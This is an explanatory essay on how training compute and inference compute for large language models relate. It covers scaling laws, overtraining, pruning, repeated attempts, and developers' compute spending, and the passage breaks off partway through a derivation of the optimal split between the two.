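# Training larger AI models and making AI cheaper to run: whether the two compete or support each other

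## What it costs to train a model and what it costs to run it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. The companies that build these models use computing power, or compute, in two ways. Training a model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Running the trained model for users, called inference, takes very little compute per answer but happens again with every question.

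Developers have been making their training runs much larger while making inference much cheaper for a given quality of answer. People disagree about how these two efforts relate. Some think they compete for the same chips, electricity and money. Others think a developer can trade one for the other, reaching the same quality of answer by using more compute to train the model and less to run it, or the reverse. Others think developers must first train a large model and then derive cheap ones from it, partly through distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's outputs. And some argue that ever larger training runs are no longer the best use of compute.

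Judging between these views takes a little arithmetic, and some care with the word "cost", which covers several different things in this debate.

### Two rules of thumb

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. It processes and generates text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

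To process one token, a chip puts each parameter through one multiplication and one addition, which is the explanation that *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) gives for the first rule: about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds a second step, the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. That step takes about twice as much arithmetic again, so training comes to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

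- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- running compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this count, omitting a text-length term that was small for the models in that study. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still estimates training compute with the same factors of 2 and 6.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model takes 200 billion FLOP per token, so by the time it has processed 30 trillion tokens, three times the training data, running it has used as much compute as training it. This ratio is the same for a model of any size, because the compute for training and for running are both proportional to the number of parameters.

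A widely used model could process 30 trillion tokens within months. The research institute Epoch AI gives the example of 300 million people each sending a model one query a day, with each query using 1,000 tokens. That makes about 110 trillion tokens a year, so the model would pass its break-even point after 100 days. Processing a single token takes very little compute compared with training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token, a trillionth as much.

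### Where the rules bend

Both rules count arithmetic, and arithmetic is only part of what a company pays for.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which keep a large share of their parameters in separate blocks, the experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) therefore counts only the active parameters. Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 billion parameters sit in experts and that one expert in ten is active for any given token. Then 19 billion parameters are active (the 10 billion that every token uses, plus 9 billion), and a token takes 38 billion FLOP, compared with 200 billion for a "dense" model of the same size. Training compute falls by the same factor, so the break-even point does not change.

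Memory is a bigger complication. A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before multiplying by it, and because a model writes one token at a time, the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token. Erdil estimates that reading all 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, takes about 24 milliseconds. A dense model that filled the chip could then write at most about 40 tokens a second for one user, and the chip's arithmetic units would be idle for most of that time. To keep them busy, providers batch requests, so that the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for many users' tokens, up to the point where the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. A provider with too few customers to fill its batches pays more for each token.

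Large models also run across many chips, which exchange intermediate results several times in each layer. Erdil finds that at scale the delays in this exchange limit speed more than memory does. For dense models, the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. If a model with 8 billion parameters generates 400 tokens a second, one with 70 billion should generate about 135 and one with 405 billion about 56, which matches what leading providers achieved.

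All this affects training less, because a developer can always fill the batches and nobody is waiting for the next word. So a FLOP probably costs more when generating text than in training, and in dollars the example model would reach break-even somewhat before its thirty trillionth token. Counts of raw compute also leave out improvements in memory and communication. By an index that includes both, described on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

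### Paid once, or paid every time

Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays before anyone uses the model, while the cost of inference grows with use. If the example model processes 3 trillion tokens in its lifetime, its training compute averages 2 trillion FLOP per token, in addition to the 200 billion FLOP needed to process each one. If it processes 300 trillion tokens, the training compute falls to 20 billion FLOP per token, a tenth of the inference compute.

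This changes what is worth saving. A developer who expects few users should worry about the training bill. A developer who expects 300 trillion tokens will spend ten times as much compute on running the model as on training it, and halving the cost of each token would save five times the entire training run. Inference was already the larger item at some companies before chatbots became popular: Epoch AI cites a Google study of three weeks in 2019, 2020 and 2021, in which inference took 60% of the company's machine-learning compute. (The final training run is also only part of the fixed bill, since developers run a great many experiments first.)

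### How large a model should be

With a fixed training budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many experimental runs, that predict how a model's error falls as it grows and sees more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one:

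error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. Both shrink slowly as N and D grow. With α at about 0.35, a tenfold increase in parameters still leaves about 45% of the second term.

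Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so doubling the parameters on a fixed compute budget means halving the data. This lowers the penalty for limited parameters and raises the penalty for limited data. Compute-optimal training uses the split that minimizes the sum of the two penalties. When α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that they are nearly equal, so the best ratio hardly changes as budgets grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the common rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

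*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had earlier recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested a smaller model trained on more data against Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and it costs a quarter as much to run. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale, but the basic finding has held up.

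The 100-billion-parameter example uses 100 training tokens per parameter, far more than is compute-optimal. Researchers call this overtraining, and developers do it deliberately. The table applies the two rules of thumb to Gopher, Chinchilla, and two ways of using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | FLOP per token when running | Break-even tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
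| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 560 billion | 0.9 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion | 4.2 trillion |
| Compute-optimal at 6 × 10²⁴ | 224 billion | 4.5 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 450 billion | about 13 trillion |
| Overtrained example | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 200 billion | 30 trillion |

By the 20-to-1 rule, the overtrained model makes somewhat more errors than the compute-optimal one, but each use of it costs less than half as much.

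Under compute-optimal training, a larger training budget produces a model that costs more to run. Parameters and data each grow with the square root of the budget, so a training run 100 times larger produces a model with ten times the parameters, and each token takes ten times the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models (the most capable of their day) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. If developers had kept to dense, compute-optimal models, the cost of a token from the newest model would have risen by about half every year. Prices per token have instead mostly fallen, partly because of mixtures of experts and overtraining.

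### Models that write before they answer

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate work before answering. It can cost the same per token as an ordinary model, but may use many times more tokens per answer. The extra spending has produced large gains. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

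Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Writing an attempt is inference and takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while training on it takes another 6. Even if the developer trains on every attempt, a quarter of the arithmetic is inference, and the share rises with each attempt the developer discards. Cheaper inference therefore makes reinforcement learning cheaper too.

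### Which cost?

Much of the disagreement about training and inference comes from people quoting different costs, and the easiest mistake is to confuse price with cost. Price is what a customer pays for a million tokens, and cost is what the provider spends to produce them. The gap can be wide for a new model that has no equal. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition brings the price down. Part of a price drop may therefore be a shrinking margin. Prices for open-weight models, whose parameters are public, are a better guide to cost because any provider can run the models and undercut the others. Erdil estimated that providers charged less than twice the chip rental cost for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, which are both open-weight.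 Published prices can also mislead because large customers often get discounts that outsiders can't see, as Zhu (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence*.

Price per token and cost per task can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To score about 27%, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold, even though the price per token nearly tripled. Conversely, a model with cheap tokens can be expensive to use if it needs many of them. Zhu finds that quality-adjusted prices per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but cannot establish any fall in the cost per completed task. The per-task result is weak evidence because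 its token counts come from one measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all the earlier months.

For the four views, the most important distinction is between fixed-capability cost and frontier running cost. Fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a set score on a set test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that a measure of this kind is finite only if the model can reach the score, so a capability has no such cost until some model has it. Frontier running cost is the cost of running the best model of the day on the test, whatever score it gets. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured both with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest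 models were larger and generated much more reasoning. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI.

Both trends can easily occur at the same company. Its customers pay less each year for the abilities of last year's models, but its own inference bill still rises if enough of them move to the newest model. A falling price therefore doesn't mean that inference will soon stop mattering in a developer's budget, nor does a rising bill mean that AI is becoming a luxury.

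## The view that training and inference compete for the same resources

AI developers train and run their models on much the same chips, and a chip can't answer users' questions while it is being used for training. People who think the two activities compete argue that a company that chooses a larger training run must serve fewer users, or serve them more slowly, while the run lasts. These limits may continue after the run ends, because the larger model needs more computing for every answer.

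### The case for rivalry

On this view, training and inference compete because computing power is scarce. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes the company as telling investors that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" to train and deploy its models. Anthropic also warned that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build AI products, might put their own needs first. Demand has raised prices too. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the price of renting a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

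Chips also need buildings and electricity, which take longer to arrange than an order for the chips. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes, and no company can add that much in a few weeks.

On this view, training and inference also compete for money and engineers. Most of the money goes to compute. By Epoch AI's count, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $180 million on compute in the first nine months of 2025. But good engineers are scarcer than their pay suggests. Those who can keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips are often the ones who could make the finished model run faster, and they can't do both at once.

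On this view, a larger model also takes more computation to run. Suppose a developer's chips deliver 10²⁵ FLOP a month, and it serves the compute-optimal model with 224 billion parameters from the earlier table, which takes about 450 billion FLOP per token. With every chip on inference, the developer can process about 22 trillion tokens a month. If it then gives half its chips for a year to a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as large as its last, it can process only about 11 trillion tokens a month during that year.

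When the run ends, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, and each token takes about 1.4 trillion FLOP. With every chip back on inference, the developer can process 7 trillion tokens a month. That is fewer than it managed with the old model on half the chips. Unless it buys more chips, it has to charge about three times as much per token to earn what it would have earned without the new model. (Mixtures of experts and overtraining reduce this second penalty, sometimes by a lot.)

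Ben Thompson explains the underlying economics in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, published in Stratechery, his newsletter on the business of technology. Internet companies grew up paying almost nothing to serve one more user. The analyst Doug O'Laughlin argued in January 2025 that reasoning models had ended this era, since better answers now took more computing. Thompson thinks the cost that matters is opportunity cost. Electricity is a small part of what a chip costs, so anyone who owns AI chips will keep them running regardless, and the real cost of using a chip for one purpose is the value of whatever else it could have been doing.

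Thompson's best evidence comes from Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, who explained on an earnings call how the company divides its GPUs. They go first to Microsoft's own AI products, such as its Copilot assistants for office work and programming, then to research and product development. The rest go to Azure, the cloud business that rents computing to other companies. Hood said Azure would have grown more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Its actual growth fell short of Wall Street's expectations. So Microsoft gave its researchers some chips that its paying customers wanted.

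Thompson applies the same reading to Mythos, a model Anthropic first offered only to a limited group of companies. Anthropic said it restricted access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Thompson accepts that the danger may be real but adds that Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing models, and that a wide release would have made the shortage much worse. Thompson is guessing at Anthropic's motives from outside the company, and both reasons could be true.

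### What the companies' accounts show

If training and inference compete, company accounts should show how resources are split between them, but few companies publish this. The most useful division is between research compute, which covers experiments, synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and final training runs, and the compute that serves users. The table combines several Epoch AI estimates.

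| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

These numbers vary in reliability. The most reliable are those for MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, because both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI row is a rough calculation based on press reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and on the finding in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly that year.

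The Anthropic row also relies on press reports. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI interpreted as all research compute. The site also reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers should have cost roughly the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

Anthropic's S-1 offers a partial check on these reports. The company spent $4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to the investor-research firm Sacra. If the press-based total of $6.8 billion for the year is right, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, up from about $2 billion in the third. That increase is believable, so the total looks sound. The split between research and inference is less certain because the S-1 figure covers both. Sacra notes that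 the figure includes spending beyond serving customers, so it cannot be used to calculate gross margin.

Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) compares the third-quarter figure with the $433 million the company spent in all of 2023.

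The third quarter also gives some of the best evidence for rivalry. About $5 billion of the $9.9 billion went on compute that Anthropic bought under short-term commitments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company's statement that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute, down from $2.08 the quarter before, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. (Charges of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity also contributed to the loss.)

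If Anthropic had plenty of low-value research work, it could have stopped some of it and used those chips to serve customers. It paid the premium instead, which suggests that it valued its research at least as highly as the expensive chips it was renting. It may also have paid the premium because work can't always be moved between chip types or between suppliers' data centers. Still, if compute had been plentiful, Anthropic probably wouldn't have spent more than half of a $9.9 billion bill at premium prices.

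OpenAI's finances were tighter. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, based on an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. A company in that position depends on investors to fund its training runs and part of its inference.

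### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The example people most often raise is OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, while GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, cost $2.50 and $10. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said subscribers on the cheaper paid plan would have to wait for access because the company had run out of GPUs.

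In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 in July from its API, the service through which developers build products on its models. It argued that GPT-4.1 matched or outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks at a much lower cost. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, priced at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5.

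The GPT-4.5 case fits the rivalry view quite well, but it doesn't show training and inference competing directly for the same compute. OpenAI trained a huge model, found it too expensive to serve widely, and made its next flagship cheaper to run. Withdrawing GPT-4.5 freed inference capacity for OpenAI's other models, but recovered none of the compute already used to train it. The training decision mattered because it had fixed, many months earlier, how much computing each answer would need.

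Epoch AI offers another explanation for OpenAI's move to a smaller training run. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, so it had enough for a larger run than before. But according to Epoch, reinforcement learning on a smaller model was at that time giving OpenAI more improvement for its compute than a bigger model would have. Epoch expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and the next generation to use more again. On this account, OpenAI chose the smaller run largely because it was the better way to train, and the lower running cost was a bonus. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

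### Experiments as the main competitor

At the companies whose spending outsiders can estimate, the one big run that produces the next model takes a small part of the research budget, although the phrase "training versus inference" suggests that this run is what competes with serving users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

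For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total research spending from the share prospectuses and estimated the cost of final runs. They started from the FLOP used to train each released model. They assumed that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in ordinary training, and less in reinforcement learning, and that a GPU costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each period of spending to the models released a quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development some months before they release it.

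The estimates have wide ranges. The video model Hailuo 02 could have cost MiniMax anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies. The estimates also measure dollars, and experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

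If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024, it would have freed about a tenth of its research compute and had no new models to sell. A company that wants more chips for its users would free many more by cutting experiments than by cutting final runs.

People who think training and inference compete have two good replies. First, many experiments exist only because a large run is coming. Developers test an idea on small models and then on larger ones before they risk it in the final run, so the cost of those tests is part of the cost of the larger model. Second, final runs' share of research spending would not stay small if only those runs grew. If OpenAI had spent ten times as much on its 2024 final runs, they would have cost $5 billion, and its research bill would have nearly doubled.

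For a developer with few users, a final training run is still a large expense compared with inference. Z.ai, for example, spent an estimated $27 million on final runs over a year and $9 million on serving its customers over six months.

But a good part of research compute goes to making inference cheaper, so the two don't simply compete. A team that tests a new mixture-of-experts design or distills a large model into a small one uses research compute, and if it succeeds, the company can serve more users with the same chips. Some research compute is also spent running inference, both to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning. The accounts record all of this as research, so outsiders can infer little from a high research share about how far a company is sacrificing cheaper service.

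Engineers' work can also support both training and inference. Anthropic told investors that it had spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips from several suppliers and four chip families. The software places training runs and customer requests, so improving it helps both.

### How long the shortage lasts

Training and inference compete most clearly when total compute is fixed, but the leading developers' total has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a seventeenfold increase in two years. In 2025, research fell from well over half of OpenAI's compute to about half as inference took a larger share. But if OpenAI spent $5 billion on research in 2024 and about $8 billion in 2025, its research spending still rose by about 60%.

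Research would have grown even faster with less demand from users if the compute budget had stayed the same. But users pay for much of that budget, at least at Anthropic, which earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute.

Money has not been Anthropic's tightest limit either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to stop compute from growing in the near future. But Anthropic could not immediately turn its cash into chips at the price it wanted. It has now committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and expects the new capacity to replace the expensive short-term chips as it comes online.

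AI companies can also rent chips to each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, which xAI, the AI developer now owned by SpaceX, had used for its own models. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site, more than it had spent on compute in 2025. xAI had to choose between training or running its own models on those chips and renting them out, though it was also planning a large expansion of the second site. The deal reduced Anthropic's compute shortage within months. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, reports that the payments to SpaceX may reach $3.1 billion a month and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

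Because Anthropic signs long contracts for computing capacity, the amount of service it gives up to train models depends on how demand compares with a forecast it made years earlier. Many of its agreements require minimum payments however much capacity it uses, while many of its customers pay by use, without a multi-year commitment. If demand is lower than expected, the company will have to pay for chips that its customers don't need, and research could use them at almost no extra cost. If demand is higher than expected, every chip used for research could have served paying customers instead.

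A shortage in one quarter is therefore a poor guide to the next three years, but the supply of chips is still limited. When Anthropic rents more chips, somebody else has fewer. The leading developers have been able to grow so fast partly because they started with a modest share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers had less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, image and video models, smaller companies' language models and much else, and the leaders can bid for it.

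Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this room for growth could run out. Suppose two companies together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's total. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world's annual spending on AI infrastructure, already approaching $1 trillion, to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without such a boom, the stock of chips would still grow, since even flat spending adds new ones every year, but a developer that wanted much more compute for its next model would have to take more of it from serving its own users.

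## The view that training compute and inference compute can be exchanged

A developer can use a larger training run to make a model that is cheaper to run, by training a small model for longer until it matches a larger one. Each answer then takes less computation. The developer can also use less compute in training and make up the difference later, by having a weaker model write more before it answers or attempt the same problem many times. On this view, many mixes of training and inference compute give the same performance, and the developer should look for the cheapest.

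When chips are scarce, a company with many users may be able to serve more people by training a model for longer, because the longer run can free more chips for inference than it uses.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in a 2023 report for Epoch AI how much training compute and inference compute can replace each other. As a rule of thumb, they found that each technique they studied saves about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of one in return for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other.

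### Training a small model for longer

Overtraining is the technique with the clearest mathematics. It follows from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for a model's error L, with its penalties for too few parameters and too little data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Writing T for training compute (6 × N × D) and R for running compute per token (2 × N) puts the same error in terms of compute alone:

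L = E + A / (R/2)^α + B / (T/3R)^β

Lowering R means using fewer parameters, which raises the first penalty. The developer can offset this by raising T to train on more data, which lowers the second penalty. Models with the same L are equally good by this measure, even if their T and R differ.

The terms of the exchange depend on the constants, and the original ones were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The old constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20, and the new ones imply about 20. The correction makes heavy overtraining much more expensive. With the old constants, a model a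 fifth of the compute-optimal size needs about 5 times the training compute to match it, and with the new ones it needs about 14 or 15 times. (*Agentic Large Language Models* still gave the old constants in October 2026.)

The blog Educating Silicon calculated the exchange from the corrected constants. In the table, the compute-optimal model counts as 1. The last column gives the break-even point, which is the extra training compute divided by the share of inference compute that the smaller model saves. If the compute-optimal model would use more inference compute than this over its time in service, the smaller model uses less compute overall.

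| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Break-even lifetime inference, in multiples of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.03 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.26 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.59 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 8.9 | 2.66 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 18.5 | 4.62 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 77 | 15.4 | 18 |
| 0.175 | 376 | 65.8 | 79 |

Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate nearly matches the row for a fifth of the parameters. They estimated that a developer could cut inference compute to a fifth (0.7 orders of magnitude) by raising training compute about 16 times (1.2 orders of magnitude). They ended their range there because each further 1% cut in inference compute would require more than 6% extra training compute.

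Suppose the original model took one unit of compute to train. The overtrained one takes 15.8 units, or 14.8 more, but uses four-fifths less compute for inference. Overtraining therefore reduces total compute only if the original model would have used more than 14.8 / 0.8 = 18.5 units on inference. For Chinchilla, that is enough to process about 78 trillion tokens.

Smaller reductions in model size save compute at much lower levels of use. Compute-optimal training is the point where shifting a little compute between parameters and data makes no difference to the error, so a small step away from it takes almost no extra compute. Cutting the parameters by a quarter takes only 3% more training compute, and even a model with few users would save more than that in inference. The extra training compute then rises quickly as the model shrinks further. If the original model's lifetime inference would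 take 18.5 times its training compute, shrinking it to a fifth of its size saves nothing, while shrinking it to 30% cuts total compute from 19.5 to about 8.2 times the original training compute. Going from a quarter of the size to a fifth reduces total compute only when the original model's lifetime inference would take more than 200 times its training compute.

The corrected formula also sets a minimum model size. Below about 15% of the compute-optimal size, the error from having too few parameters alone exceeds the original model's two penalties combined, and no amount of data can make up for it. This rules out an example from Villalobos and Atkinson in which a developer matches Chinchilla with a tenth of the inference compute by using 100 times the training compute.

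Developers have overtrained heavily all the same. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion, about 1,900 per parameter. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared the number of active parameters in published models with the compute-optimal number for their training compute. The ratio of actual to optimal size has been falling by about 42% a year, halving roughly every 15 months.

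Developers who train smaller models on more text will eventually run short of it. To match Chinchilla at a fifth of its size, a developer would need about 110 trillion training tokens, seven times what Meta used for Llama 3. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) gives the extreme case of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the compute-optimal amount. Because useful data is limited, researchers are looking for ways to spend more compute on each piece of training text without making the finished model more expensive to run.

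### Pruning, repeated attempts and longer reasoning

A developer can also shrink a model after training it. In the kind of pruning that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer trains the model, removes the 20% of parameters closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. After about ten rounds, only a tenth of the parameters remain. Each round trains a model four-fifths the size of the last, so the whole process takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. In the largest models they had data for, pruning cut inference compute tenfold and took about five times the training compute. These were image models, though, and the researchers suspected that the largest ones had memorized their training data, which would make pruning look more effective than it is.

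Other techniques use more inference compute to save training compute. The simplest is to let the model attempt a problem several times. If it solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving the problem within ten attempts and a 99.5% chance within fifty.

Replacing training compute with inference compute works best when answers are easy to check, as with programs that can be tested or formal proofs that a computer can verify. Using data from AlphaCode, a programming system that DeepMind built in 2022, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a million times more inference might replace a thousand times more training if AlphaCode could test every attempt. When it had to choose ten attempts to submit, 28 times more inference replaced ten times more training,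 and after that further attempts stopped helping because it couldn't reliably pick out the good ones. The larger estimate is shaky because it extends the fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and in a similar test on mathematics problems the gains did level off.

The table gives the widest exchange they found for each technique.

| Technique | More of | Less of | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
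| Overtraining | training, 16 times | inference, 5 times | language models |
| Pruning | training, about 10 times | inference, about 10 times | image models |
| Searching ahead through possible moves | inference, 40 times | training, 40 times | Hex, a board game |
| Repeated attempts, ten submitted | inference, 28 times | training, 10 times | programming |
| Repeated attempts, all checked | inference, 1 million times | training, 1,000 times | programming |

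A developer can combine some of these methods. In Hex, combining overtraining and search gave an exchange nearly as wide as the sum of the two separate ones. Overtraining and pruning probably don't combine, since both save compute by shrinking the model. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to extend the exchange to two or three orders of magnitude at most, unless checking answers took little compute. They also predicted that companies would sell the public a version that is cheap to run and keep a stronger, more expensive one for themselves and a few customers. OpenAI's costly ARC-AGI run with o3 was fairly close to the more expensive version they described.

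In 2023, researchers had too little data to estimate how much training compute longer reasoning could replace. Reasoning models have since provided some. According to Ruiloba Portilla, a model of similar size that doesn't reason would need about ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model on certain science and mathematics tests.

### Dividing compute between the two

If a developer can exchange training for inference, it has to decide how much compute to use for each. Erdil proposed an answer in 2024, in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Altman had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on about 10 trillion tokens, and each token took three times as much compute in training as in inference, so OpenAI's yearly inference used about as much compute as one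 training run. Erdil asked why neither was far larger than the other.

Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and each tenfold increase in training compute lets it cut inference compute tenfold. After one such exchange, it uses 10 units for each, and its total falls from 101 to 20. After a second, it would use 100 for training and 1 for inference, and its total would return to 101.

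The general case takes a line of calculus. Let T be training compute and I lifetime inference, and suppose that b orders of magnitude more training buy a orders of magnitude less inference. If the developer moves a distance t along this exchange, its total becomes

T × 10^(bt) + I × 10^(−at)

At the cheapest mix, a tiny move in either direction leaves the total unchanged, so the slope at t = 0 must be zero. That gives b × T = a × I, and the training share of the total is

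T / (T + I) = a / (a + b)

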